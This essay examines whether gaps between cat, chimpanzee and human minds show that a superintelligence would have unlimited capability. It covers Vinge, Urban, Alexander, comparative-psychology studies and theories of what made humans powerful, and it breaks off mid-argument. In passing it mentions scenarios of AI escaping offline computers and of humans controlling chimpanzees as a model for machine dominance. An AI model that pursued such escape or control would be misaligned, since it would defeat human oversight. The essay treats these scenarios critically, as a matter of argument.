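# Whether Gaps Between Levels of Intelligence Show That a Superintelligence Would Have Unbounded Capability

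## The argument and its three possible conclusions

The gap argument is an inference about artificial intelligence (AI) from the differences between animal minds. In its simplest form, its premise is that each animal understands little of what a more intelligent one does. A cat may watch a chimpanzee fish termites out of a mound with a stick and learn nothing about tools, and a chimpanzee may live for years beside a bank and never find out what the people inside are doing. The conclusion is that if someone built a machine as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees, humans would understand little of what it did and could set no limit on what it could do.

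Writers on the risks of AI often use this argument, but they draw different conclusions from it. Some conclude only that machines could be much more intelligent than people. Others conclude that people could not understand what such a machine was doing, or that its abilities would be unlimited. A reader can accept that machines will surpass people and still doubt that their abilities would be unlimited.

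### Terms

In this debate, intelligence means roughly the ability to learn, reason and plan well enough to reach goals in many kinds of situations. Capability is what an agent can bring about, given its mind, tools, knowledge and resources. Capability can easily change while intelligence stays the same. A structural engineer stranded on a desert island is as intelligent as before but can no longer put up a skyscraper.

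A level of intelligence is a rank in an ordering of minds, such as cat, chimpanzee and human. Philosophers disagree about whether minds can be ordered this way. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, for example, describes a "nonlinear" model, in which doing very well on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, is no reason to expect broad ability on other tasks.

A gap is the difference between two adjacent levels. People measure it either by what each mind can do or by how much the lower mind understands of the higher. These measures can disagree, since someone who cannot play the violin at all may follow a violinist's performance very well. Gaps can also differ in size. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) summarises the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's scale from mouse to Einstein, on which the distance from mouse to chimpanzee is much larger than the distance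 from an average person to Einstein.

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. This is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), of an intellect far above human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Two other definitions are stricter. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) requires the machine to far surpass every human in every intellectual domain, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, requires it to outperform large organisations of people. All of these definitions compare the machine with humans. None of them includes the claim that it could accomplish any task, so that claim needs a separate argument.

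### Where the argument comes from

An early version of the cat comparison appears in Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men*, which describes humanity's remote descendants on Neptune. Stapledon wrote that a present-day human who arrived among them would no more suspect the culture around him "than a cat in London suspects the existence of finance or literature". The blog post *Two Future Species* (2022) discusses this line alongside a Poul Anderson novel in which a far-future species comes after humans as humans came after apes, and one character asks how much *Australopithecus* could know for certain about us. Stapledon's comparison has only two terms, the cat and the human, and it concerns only understanding, not what the Neptunians could or could not do.

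Comparing humans with animals suggests what a higher mind might be like, but not how one could come about. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed a way in 1966. He argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at all such activities could design still better machines. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out the repetition that Good left implicit, in which one system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at creating systems than the one before.

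The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge joined the two ideas in *Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He wrote that animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by simulating what-ifs in their heads. He argued that machines running such simulations much faster still would bring a future as different from the human past as humans are from "the lower animals". He reported that science-fiction writers, who extrapolate for a living, already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

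Vinge then distinguished two ways in which a mind might exceed ours. "Weak superhumanity" describes a mind like a human one that thinks faster. He asked readers to imagine being locked in at home by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He argued that the prisoners would surely find a way out within some years of their own time, each of which would be about half a minute to the masters. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed. Vinge could not say precisely what it would be, so he offered the analogy of a dog whose mind has been enormously speeded up, and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would "add up to any human insight."

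The implied answer is no. If no amount of extra speed would make a dog's mind equal to a human's, then the two differ in something other than speed, and a mind above ours might differ from ours in that way too. Vinge thought that many speculations about superintelligence pictured only a fast human-like mind, and that thinking about minds that differ from ours in more than speed would lead to better guesses about the future.

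The best-known version of the argument is probably Tim Urban's, from two long 2015 posts on his blog *Wait But Why*. Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, judged that they were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since a 2006 book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Urban (2015), in *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, starts with a chimpanzee that can become familiar with humans and skyscrapers. He says it can never grasp that humans made the skyscrapers, because in its world anything so huge is part of nature. So the chimpanzee can't build a skyscraper or even realise that anyone could.

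Urban then draws a staircase of intelligence with humans on one of the lower steps. In a passage that the blogger Mike Davidson reproduced, Urban calls a machine two steps above us "only slightly superintelligent", though it would be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees. We could never comprehend what it did, even if it tried to explain. A machine near the top would be to us as we are to ants, and could spend years trying and failing to teach us the simplest part of what it knew. A machine would climb the staircase through the runaway self-improvement that Good described. As Kottke (2015) summarizes the posts in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, a program as intelligent as a village idiot improves itself until it reaches Einstein's level, finds the work easier there, and makes larger leaps from then on.

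Urban has also put the point more cautiously. In a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school magazine, he said that "we might not even be able to understand" what a superintelligence had done. "Might not" is much weaker than "never" because it allows that an explanation could succeed.

Scott Alexander presented the argument as a quarrel between speculators and "sober" people in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, a May 2025 post on his blog *Astral Codex Ten*. The speculators make predictions that sound like magic, such as AI systems that escape from computers with no network connection, build nanomachines from simple parts, or transform the economy in months. The sober people answer that some of this may be physically impossible, and that being clever does not help anyone do the physically impossible. The speculators reply that everything looks impossible to someone "800 IQ points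 too dumb to figure it out". They give the example of a chimpanzee that might feel safe from humans in a tree because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. They then ask what strategies are as far beyond our thinking as helicopters are beyond a chimpanzee's.

Alexander offers an answer for the sober side, which is that the step from chimpanzee to human may have been a one-time gain. Humans are not infinitely intelligent, but they may have something like infinite imagination, since anyone can tell a story about a starship even though nobody can build one. If a much more intelligent being did build one, people would recognise it as the sort of thing they expected. There may then be no helicopters left, in the sense of inventions people cannot imagine, only "a lot of starships that might or might not get built". Alexander does not settle the dispute in this passage,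 which leads into a test of how well one of OpenAI's models could tell where a photograph had been taken.

The onlooker could build neither the helicopter nor the starship, but could imagine only the starship. The sober side can therefore grant that a superintelligence would do many things that humans cannot, and deny only that those things would be of a kind that would surprise us.

### The premises

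With the illustrations removed, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Minds fall into levels of intelligence, with cats below chimpanzees and chimpanzees below humans.
2. A mind at one level understands the minds at the next level only in part.
3. Each step up has brought a large gain in capability.
4. The same pattern continues above humans.
5. Humans can therefore set no limit on what a superintelligence could do.

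Premise 1 does not require intelligence to be a single number, though many people who use the argument talk as if it were. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page from the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, grants that animal intelligence is not a simple scalar but maintains that there is "a clear and qualitative gap between us and the chimpanzees". On this view, an ordering of minds can be rough and leave some pairs unranked, as long as it places humans above chimpanzees and leaves room above humans.

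Premises 2 and 3 correspond to the two ways of measuring a gap. Stapledon's cat illustrates only the failure to understand. Urban's chimpanzee illustrates both failures, which is part of why the example is effective and also why it is hard to tell which failure makes it persuasive. In discussions of AI risk, the gain in premise 3 is often control over others. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* describes the reasoning that humans are somewhat like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and that humans now control the future of life on earth, including the future of chimpanzees.

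Premise 4 extends the argument from animals to machines and combines three claims. The first is that there is at least one more level above the human one. The second is that humans would understand that level as poorly as chimpanzees understand ours. The third is that the new level would bring a gain in capability comparable to the earlier gains. Someone can hold any one of these without the others. Alexander's sober people, for example, accept that a being much smarter than us could exist and could build what we cannot, but they doubt that we would fail to understand it in the way chimpanzees fail to understand us.

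### Three conclusions

People who accept the argument take away different things from it, and the statement in line 5 is only one of them.

The modest conclusion is that minds well above the human level are possible. It requires levels, at least in the loose sense that some minds are more able than others across the board, and gains in capability that continue past humans. It therefore depends on premises 1, 3 and 4, with premise 4 taken only as a claim about capability. It doesn't need premise 2, because a machine might far outdo people by methods that a patient person could follow from beginning to end. Vinge's fast-thinking mind, for example, would think much as humans do but accomplish far more in a day.

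The modest conclusion is compatible with a ceiling, meaning a limit on performance in some task that no increase in intelligence can pass. *Plenty of Room Above Us* calls the human level "a minor pit stop" on the way to the highest intelligence that physics allows, which implies that intelligence can go far beyond ours but not without limit. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book also acknowledges that artificial superintelligences could have limitations while still far outclassing humans.

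Some arguments for the modest conclusion don't involve animals. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* considers what would have to be true if general machine intelligence could not rise above the human level. One possibility is a lasting balance, in which for every activity where machines dominate humans there is another where humans dominate machines. Such a balance becomes harder to defend each time machines take over another activity. This reasoning would hold even if the gap argument failed.

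The incomprehension conclusion is that humans could understand a superintelligence's methods only in part, or not at all. It needs premises 1 and 2, along with premise 4 as a claim that the limits on chimpanzees' understanding of humans also apply to humans' understanding of the machine. It does not need premise 3. Urban's posts contain the extreme version, on which no explanation would ever help. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defends a much milder one with an analogy from the theory of computation. Computer scientists rank abstract machines by the sets of strings that each can recognise. The simplest kind, a finite-state machine, has a fixed amount of memory. It cannot check whether brackets balance when they may nest to any depth, because it would have to keep count without limit. A machine with an additional kind of memory, a stack, can do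 so easily. The paper compares people and superintelligent systems to a lower and a higher class of machine, and concludes that people will in practice fail to comprehend some of the explanations such systems produce. It adds that, given infinite time, people would in theory belong to the same class as these systems.

The unbounded conclusion is that there is no upper limit to what a superintelligence could do. Yudkowsky puts it most plainly in an early essay that Urban quotes, where he writes that there are "no hard problems", only problems that are hard for a given level of intelligence, and that all of them become obvious at a high enough level. *The Power of Intelligence* reaches a similar thought through the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect vast enough to calculate the whole future of the universe from its present state. If the world is that predictable,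 one might expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to excel in every domain, and the essay sets out to question this expectation.

The conclusion that capability has no upper limit requires the strongest assumptions of the three. Premises 1, 3 and 4 imply that a mind at any level above the human one could do more than humans can. For capability to be unlimited, the levels must also continue without end, and the gains from each level must not shrink so fast that total capability stays below some ceiling.

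Many people instead reach the unbounded conclusion from the limits of human understanding. They reason that humans could not follow a superintelligence, so humans could not say where its powers stop, and therefore its powers do not stop. The first part of this reasoning uses premises 2 and 4 and ends at line 5, which is only about what humans can identify. The unbounded conclusion is about the machine itself, so it needs an additional premise, that a limit nobody can identify does not exist. But the speed of light was already the upper limit for any vehicle in 1800, when nobody could have told an engineer so.

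Several prominent writers accept much of the argument for unbounded capability but stop short of that conclusion. In a passage that Urban also quotes, Bostrom finds it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve "or at least help us solve". His claim is limited to what he can think of, and it includes problems that a superintelligence would only help solve. Genewein and colleagues describe a continuum of machine intelligence that runs far past the human level to a theoretical endpoint. But they also write that progress far beyond human-level AI would not make a superintelligence omnipotent, and that such a system would not necessarily be able to cure ageing, upload human brains or build structures around stars to capture their energy.

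## Whether cats, chimpanzees and humans stand on one scale

Premise 1 puts cats below chimpanzees and chimpanzees below humans, and the rest of the argument extends that series upward. How much the extension can establish depends on the kind of scale used.

### Order, distance and zero

An ordinal scale, the weakest kind, gives only an order. The finishing places in a race show who beat whom, but not by how much. An interval scale also has equal steps, so you can compare differences. On the Celsius scale, the difference between 10 and 20 degrees equals the difference between 20 and 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is only the point where water freezes. A ratio scale, such as weight, also has a true zero, so one person can weigh twice as much as another.

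If we know only how cats, chimpanzees and humans rank in intelligence, we can't tell how large the gaps between them are. Numbering them 1, 2 and 3 makes the two gaps equal. Numbering them 1, 2 and 100 makes the human lead over chimpanzees 98 times the chimpanzee lead over cats, and 1, 99 and 100 makes the human lead tiny by comparison. All three numberings fit the ranking equally well. So on an ordinal scale, the statement "the next gap will be as large as the last one" has no definite meaning. It needs at least an interval scale to have one, and even then it might be false, just as a ten-degree rise today doesn't guarantee another tomorrow.

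The gap argument gives the order of cats, chimpanzees and humans but not the distances between them. The steps on Urban's staircase are equally high only because Urban drew them that way. Some skills do have scales with meaningful distances. In chess, a difference in Elo rating corresponds to an expected score between two players. But a chess rating applies only to chess, and nobody has a comparable rating for minds as different as a cat's and a person's.

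### The ladder of nature

Psychologists have also disputed the order itself. Ranking animals from lower to higher goes back to Aristotle's ladder of nature, the *scala naturae*. In 1969, Hodos and Campbell accused comparative psychologists, who study differences between species' minds, of still relying on it. One of their targets was M. E. Bitterman, who had classed the learning of goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys as "ratlike" or "fishlike" and had written of new abilities appearing "as we ascend the phyletic scale". According to Macphail's summary in *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (1987), they objected that evolution produces a branching tree. Every living species is at the tip of its own branch, so there is no scale to ascend, and rats are not higher animals than goldfish.

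A textbook by Dewey (2007) applies the point to rat, cat, monkey and human, a series very like the one in the gap argument. Monkeys did not descend from cats, nor humans from chimpanzees. These animals have been evolving separately for millions of years, and each thinks in its own way. Putting them in a line wrongly suggests that a slightly smarter rat would think like a cat, and that a smart monkey would think like a dull human.

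This is right about ancestry, but we can rank species by ability without relying on how they are related. A horse and a bicycle have no common ancestor, and we can still say which is faster. Macphail thought the criticism justified, but he wrote that it would be reasonable to call one species more intelligent than another if it could solve a wider range of problems, even if the two had evolved along quite different paths. Other psychologists wanted to keep more of the ladder. *Anangenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology* replies to Campbell and Hodos by defending a modified version, in which evolution brings improvement and complexity is a sign of it.

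Cats, chimpanzees and humans are at the tips of separate evolutionary branches. Cats were not evolving into chimpanzees, nor chimpanzees into humans. Ranking the three by ability therefore doesn't trace a single process, so the gap argument can't use the ranking to show where such a process would lead if it continued.

### Tests across species

In 1982 Macphail surveyed the experiments on vertebrates and concluded that nobody had yet demonstrated a difference in intellect, in kind or in degree, among non-human vertebrates. He proposed that psychologists assume there is none until someone finds one. He attributed humans' superior intellect to an inborn device for acquiring language.

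His reason was that an animal can fail a test without being any less intelligent. It may not be hungry enough to care about the reward, or it may have wings when the apparatus requires hands. In an example he took from Bitterman's work, rats that had been running for 256 food pellets slowed down sharply when experimenters cut the reward to 16, and ran more slowly than rats that had only ever received 16. Goldfish that went from 40 worms to 4 kept swimming as fast as before. Bitterman concluded that rats, unlike fish, form expectations and so can be disappointed. But with some kinds of reward, rats don't slow down either, and a later experiment of Bitterman's own showed that goldfish can learn to associate one stimulus with another, the ability he had said they lacked.

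If Macphail is right, the series has only two levels, with humans on one and every other vertebrate on the other. Premise 3, that each step up has brought a large gain in capability, would then rest on a single gap, which isn't enough to show a pattern.

The best reply to Macphail looks at many tests together. Poor eyesight or lack of appetite might explain why an animal does badly on one test, but is much less likely to explain why the same animals do badly on many unrelated tests. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, applied this reasoning to primates, most of which have similar eyes and hands. They gathered published results on 24 genera (groups of closely related species) from 30 test procedures covering nine kinds of problem. In one kind, the animal had to work food off a bent wire, and in another it had to choose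 which of several crossing strings was tied to the food.

Their statistical model treated a genus's performance on a test as the sum of three things: general ability, a bonus or penalty for that kind of problem, and chance. The bonuses and penalties mattered very little. General ability alone correctly predicted 194 of 229 comparisons between pairs of genera, about 85%, and the great apes did significantly better than every other group. There were exceptions, including one procedure in which macaques beat chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans. Still, this is good evidence that some primates are generally more able than others, and it weakens Macphail's position considerably.

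Deaner and colleagues' data were ranks, so they couldn't show how far apart the genera are or whether the steps between them are equal. To get distances, Deaner and colleagues assumed in advance that general ability follows a bell curve. A different assumption would have given different distances from the same ranks. They also call the idea of ranking animals on a one-dimensional scale "flawed", and claim only that some groups have an ability that helps in many situations. Their sample contained neither cats nor humans, so it supports an order among primates but doesn't test the gap between cats and chimpanzees or the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

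A later project by MacLean and colleagues, described in *The comparative science of “self-control”*, covered more of the animal kingdom, testing 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In the first, an animal got used to finding food in one place, then watched someone move it, and had to resist searching in the old place. In the second, the animal learned to reach around to the side of an opaque cylinder for food. The experimenters then swapped in a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to keep reaching around the side instead of grabbing at the food it could now see. The best predictor of success was absolute brain volume, which seems to place all 36 species on a single scale.

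Test scores and brain size stopped fitting a single line when researchers tested more birds. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) reports that these birds matched the great apes with far smaller brains. *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016) points out that, among birds, the larger-brained species still did better. So there seem to be at least two lines, one for birds and one for mammals, with birds reaching the same scores at much smaller brain sizes.

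Results also depend on the task. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reanalysed the task with the moved food and found that monkeys and apes were the only group to do better than chance, although the data included very few birds. Parrots are among the best animals at turning down a small reward now for a larger one later. Yet *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* asks whether they are bad at stopping a useless movement or whether the cylinder is a bad way to measure it. *The comparative science of "self-control"* argues that results on the two tasks give no insight into how self-control evolved.

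### Cats and chimpanzees

There is less direct evidence than one might expect that chimpanzees are more intelligent than cats, though most people would rank them that way. Macphail observed that reports on problem-solving in animals had generally covered only one species. Researchers have given both cats and chimpanzees a test in which they hide food in a container, move the container behind a screen, leave the food there and show the animal the empty container. Chimpanzees can usually work out where the food must be, but cats usually can't. This fits the expected order, though Macphail would want to rule out that the cats failed because they weren't interested.

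A recent experiment makes chimpanzees look more capable in this comparison. ThePrint's *AI thinks it’s smart. Chimps may beg to differ* describes a study in which researchers at a sanctuary in Uganda asked chimpanzees to choose between two canisters, either of which might hold a treat. The study had five parts, with 15 to 23 chimpanzees in each. Sometimes the animals could see the food through a window, and sometimes they could only hear it rattle. The researchers then added, removed or changed the evidence and let the chimpanzees change their minds. In one case, the fruit they had seen turned out to be a picture. The chimpanzees disregarded it and used a weaker clue they remembered to find the food.

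Philosophers had for centuries treated this kind of reasoning as uniquely human, so the result shortens the list of differences between chimpanzees and us. It doesn't show how large the remaining difference is, or that cats can't reason the same way. Macphail's rule was that nobody may conclude that a species lacks an ability another has shown until someone has searched for it convincingly, with a test suited to the animal.

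Chimpanzees have appeared to outperform humans in at least one skill. In 2007 the primatologists Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee named Ayumu remembered the positions of five numerals, shown on a screen for about a fifth of a second, more accurately than university students did. Critics replied that Ayumu had practised a great deal and the students had not, and people later reached similar accuracy after practising. If the critics are right, the result shows the effect of training more than a difference between species, and in either case the task tests only a small part of what the two species can do.

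### Brains as a measuring stick

Because behaviour at best ranks species, one might look to the brain to measure the distances between them. Brain mass and neuron count have a true zero, so a scale built on them would be a ratio scale. In later work, Deaner and colleagues found that overall brain size predicts performance across non-human primates better than the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body mass. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* calls the result counterintuitive and notes that researchers still lack a coherent framework for it.

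Neither brain size nor the encephalization quotient is a reliable measure of intelligence across all animals. An elephant's brain weighs 4.5 to 5 kilograms, three to four times as much as a human's, according to *The elephant brain in numbers*. Deaner acknowledged in a Grand Valley State University news release that it is hard to imagine that elephants and whales are smarter than we are. The encephalization quotient ranks humans first, at 7 or 8, but puts the African elephant at 1.3, about the same as a camel or a squirrel.

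The argument's three animals do fall in the expected order when ranked by the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. A cat has roughly a quarter of a billion, a chimpanzee six billion and a human sixteen billion. Humans have about ten billion more than chimpanzees, a larger difference than the nearly six billion between chimpanzees and cats. But the ratio is larger between cats and chimpanzees, because a chimpanzee has about 24 times as many neurons as a cat, while a human has fewer than three times as many as a chimpanzee. To choose between these two ways of comparing the gaps, we would need to know how capability grows with the number of neurons, which would require a scale of capability.

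### One scale for machines

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) extends the doubts about animals to AI. He says people picture intelligence like loudness, as a single quantity that rises from small animals to geniuses to a superintelligence. He asks readers to rank eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus, a cat and a gorilla, and says there is no scientific evidence that they fall on a single line. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, and a calculator is far better than us at arithmetic. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and that future machines will be different from us without being above us.

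*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, gives a more careful argument. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to reach goals in various environments. To express this as one number, someone would have to list the kinds of task, decide how much each one counts, and add up the scores. One sensible choice of weights might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another equally sensible choice would give a very different figure, and no fact about intelligence makes either choice correct.

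Even without a single scale of intelligence, some minds can still be ranked. Suppose mind A scores 90 on one test and 40 on another, while mind B scores 60 and 80. If the tests count equally, B ranks higher, with an average of 70 to A's 65. If the first test counts three times as much as the second, A ranks higher, with 77.5 to 65. The order of A and B therefore depends on how the tests are weighted. But a third mind that scores 50 and 30 comes last under any weighting, because it scores below A and B on both tests. So Kelly goes too far when he calls "smarter than humans" meaningless.

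Current AI systems do have a profile unlike ours. *Humanity's First Exam* (Oran Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy. People did worst on mathematical and reasoning questions, with 76% and 77% correct, and best on questions about images, with 84%. The models did best on mathematical questions, with 98%, and worst on images, with 83%. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would be a complete reversal. Logical deduction, for example, was the hardest category for people, but models almost always got it right. The reversed order of difficulty is more reliable than the percentages themselves, which aren't comparable because people and models answered different sets of questions and the researchers had picked questions that made some model fail.

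Abilities are also uneven within a single field. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides vision into 21 abilities. The model GPT-6-Astra ranked first outright in 11 of them and tied for first in 3, and other models led in the remaining 7.

But a mind can be uneven and still be better than another at almost everything. For *Humanity's First Exam*, the researchers chose questions that people find easy and earlier models had got wrong. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of the questions in the final version correctly on a single try. People averaged 90.8% on the 136 questions from which the researchers built the test, even though the researchers had kept only questions that at least three out of four people solved. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect humans to keep some advantages for as long as our architecture differs from the machines'. That may be true, since they also count skills such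 as grasping objects with five fingers, but a machine could still be ahead of us in most of what matters.

### What the human lead over chimpanzees establishes

In the online supplement to their book, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that intelligence isn't a fluid that researchers can simply pump out of the ground in greater quantities, and that a gain in intelligence may not bring an equal gain in power. They reply that humans have still far surpassed chimpanzees, and have reached the moon despite the many limitations of human intelligence.

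The reply does show that two very unequal minds can be ranked. Humans and chimpanzees are much like A and C in the example. The match isn't perfect, because a measure that counted almost nothing except memory for flashed numerals could put a chimpanzee first, but every reasonable weighting for general intelligence puts humans ahead. Every reasonable weighting could one day put a machine ahead of us too, even if the machine still miscounted coffee mugs in a photograph.

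The reply does not establish the size of a step. A beats C by 40 points on the first test and by 10 on the second, so A ranks higher whatever the weights, but its overall lead can be anything between 10 and 40 points depending on which weights we choose. For the same reason, nobody can use the human lead over chimpanzees to measure an equal step above us. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to measure one. They write that a qualitative gap "could still open up" between machines and people, but don't say how large it would be.

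## What separated humans from chimpanzees, and whether it can happen again

Premise 3 of the gap argument is that each step up in intelligence has brought a large gain in capability. The best example is the step from chimpanzees to humans, who decide how much forest chimpanzees have left to live in. To judge whether a step above humans would bring a similar gain, we need to know what caused this one. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, write that what makes human thinking unique "remains poorly understood".

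### Better brains or accumulated culture

Researchers offer two main explanations. The first is that each human brain is much better than a chimpanzee's. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) defend a version of this in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*. They think human brains can store more information than other primates' brains, and can pass more of it between memory, attention and learning in a given time. They don't think humans also need a special inborn device for language or for working out what others are thinking.

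A difference of degree in capacity can produce a difference in kind. For example, an animal must hold four items in memory to notice that the sequence ABAB repeats, so one that can hold only three can't notice it. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a puzzle-box experiment in which some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one- or two-stage solutions by watching. Only the human children, aged three and four, learned the three-stage solution.

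On the second explanation, humans became powerful by accumulating culture, meaning the tools, techniques and ideas that people learn from one another, largely through language. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, call a community that pools its knowledge a collective brain. They point out that calculus, the telephone and natural selection each occurred independently to more than one person. This is more likely if the ingredients were already in circulation than if each idea had needed a rare genius.

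Dwarkesh Podcast's *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* describes how European explorers regularly starved to death in places where foragers had thrived for thousands of years. The explorers presumably had brains as good as the foragers', but they didn't know how to live there. Such knowledge can be intricate. For example, cassava, a starchy root, can cause cyanide poisoning unless the cook puts it through about ten steps of preparation.

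The gap argument fits better with the view that humans became powerful through better brains than with the view that they did so through accumulated culture. On the first view, a machine with a still better "brain" might gain a similar advantage over us. On the second, a clever machine would have to compete with everything that billions of people know and have built, and being smarter than any one of them might not help it much.

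### Apes and two-year-olds on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tried to separate the two explanations in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of hidden food or judging which of two amounts was larger. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks.

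If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have led by about the same margin on both kinds of task. If humans are instead born with a special talent for learning from others, children too young for school should have led only on the social tasks. The table gives the average scores and some individual tasks.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
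|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Locating food by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Tracking food whose location changes | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using a stick to reach food | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Following a person's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |
| Gesturing to get hidden food | 72% | 74% | 73% |

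Herrmann and colleagues concluded that children's early talent for social learning lets them absorb what their group knows, and that most other distinctively human skills come from this. They expect a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few of those skills.

The tie on physical tasks depends heavily on the task with the stick, which each participant tried only once. Without that task, the children would have averaged about 73% and the chimpanzees 67%. The children's lead over chimpanzees on social tasks is more robust. Leaving out the task with the largest difference, copying a demonstrated solution, cuts that lead from 38 points to 20. Herrmann and colleagues noticed that the children did better on the physical tasks that involved working out a hidden cause. They allow that the human speciality may be understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's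 thoughts.

Other primatologists, de Waal, Boesch and Horner, argued in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* (2008) that the tests were unfair to the apes. The children sat with a parent, heard spoken instructions and were tested by a member of their own species, while the apes were alone, in confinement, and tested by a human. Herrmann's team replied that most of these differences would have lowered the apes' scores on the physical tasks too, so only the tester's species could explain why the apes did badly only on the social tasks. The team cited an earlier experiment in which apes had learned no better from another ape than from a human, and added that the children had been shyer with the testers than the apes were.

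Toddlers are also a poor comparison because they differed from the apes in age and upbringing. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, note that the apes were between 3 and 21 years old, so none was the same age as the children. The children had also spent their lives among people who point at things. In an earlier study they discuss, two apes raised in human surroundings used pointing to find hidden objects about as well as children did. Tomasello and Call (2008) defended such comparisons, arguing that careful experiments control for most of the differences in testing and that nobody has shown captive apes to be less able than wild ones.

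Whether apes or children do better on a test can depend on the children's age. *Comparing the Performances of Apes (Gorilla gorilla, Pan troglodytes, Pongo pygmaeus)* reports that chimpanzees and orangutans did better than four-year-olds but worse than six- and eight-year-olds in a puzzle where the solver has to add water to a tube until a peanut floats within reach, though it cautions that the procedures differed. Herrmann and colleagues chose two-year-olds because school hadn't yet changed them, but a two-year-old's brain is also still developing. Between the ages of two and eight, children learn from other people and their brains become more capable, and the peanut experiment doesn't show which of these puts older children ahead.

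Cantlon and Piantadosi can explain even the social scores without a special social talent. Learning by observation demands more capacity than working alone, because the learner has to take in the demonstration at another person's pace. On their view, the apes failed to copy because too much information arrived too quickly.

Scores on these tasks are also weak evidence of a species' power. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored much like apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens.

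### Modern brains with little power

The timing of human success supports the culture explanation. A commenter on the blog post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* quotes the writer David Chapman as saying that for hundreds of thousands of years humans "were not more powerful than chimpanzees". Chapman thinks powerful technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution and not because people were born smarter. The industrial revolution also came far too quickly for brains to have evolved much.

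According to another commenter, *Homo sapiens* appeared about 200,000 years ago, farming 12,000 years ago and writing perhaps 5,000 years ago. On these figures, our species spent 94% of its history without farms. The mental ability for farming and writing seems to have existed long before either appeared. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* analyses sequences of signs that hunter-gatherers made in Central Europe. These sequences could carry about as much information as the earliest proto-cuneiform, the forerunner of Mesopotamian writing, which appeared some 35,000 years later.

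Chapman exaggerates a little. People had settled Australia and the Americas before anyone farmed, while chimpanzees never left Africa. *Mortality rates among wild chimpanzees* (2001) puts a wild chimpanzee's life expectancy at birth below 15 years and reports that modern hunter-gatherers survive considerably better. Those hunter-gatherers have inherited a great deal of culture, though, so they may not be a good guide to the earliest humans. Henrich thinks human ancestors began accumulating culture well over a million years ago, in which case even the first *Homo sapiens* would have inherited some.

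Still, most of the rise in human power happened with no known improvement in the brain. Someone who favours the brain explanation can answer that the improvement came first but took a long time to have its full effect, because people had to build up knowledge almost from nothing. A machine wouldn't face the same wait if it could start by learning what humans have already written down.

### Differences that can arise only once

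The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), uses the culture explanation to argue against the comparison between chimpanzees and AI. He argues that the two most important differences between modern humans and chimpanzees are that humans have symbolic language and that they improve on their ancestors' technology. Vinding calls each a zero-to-one difference, meaning that humans have an ability chimpanzees lack altogether, rather than more of an ability both have.

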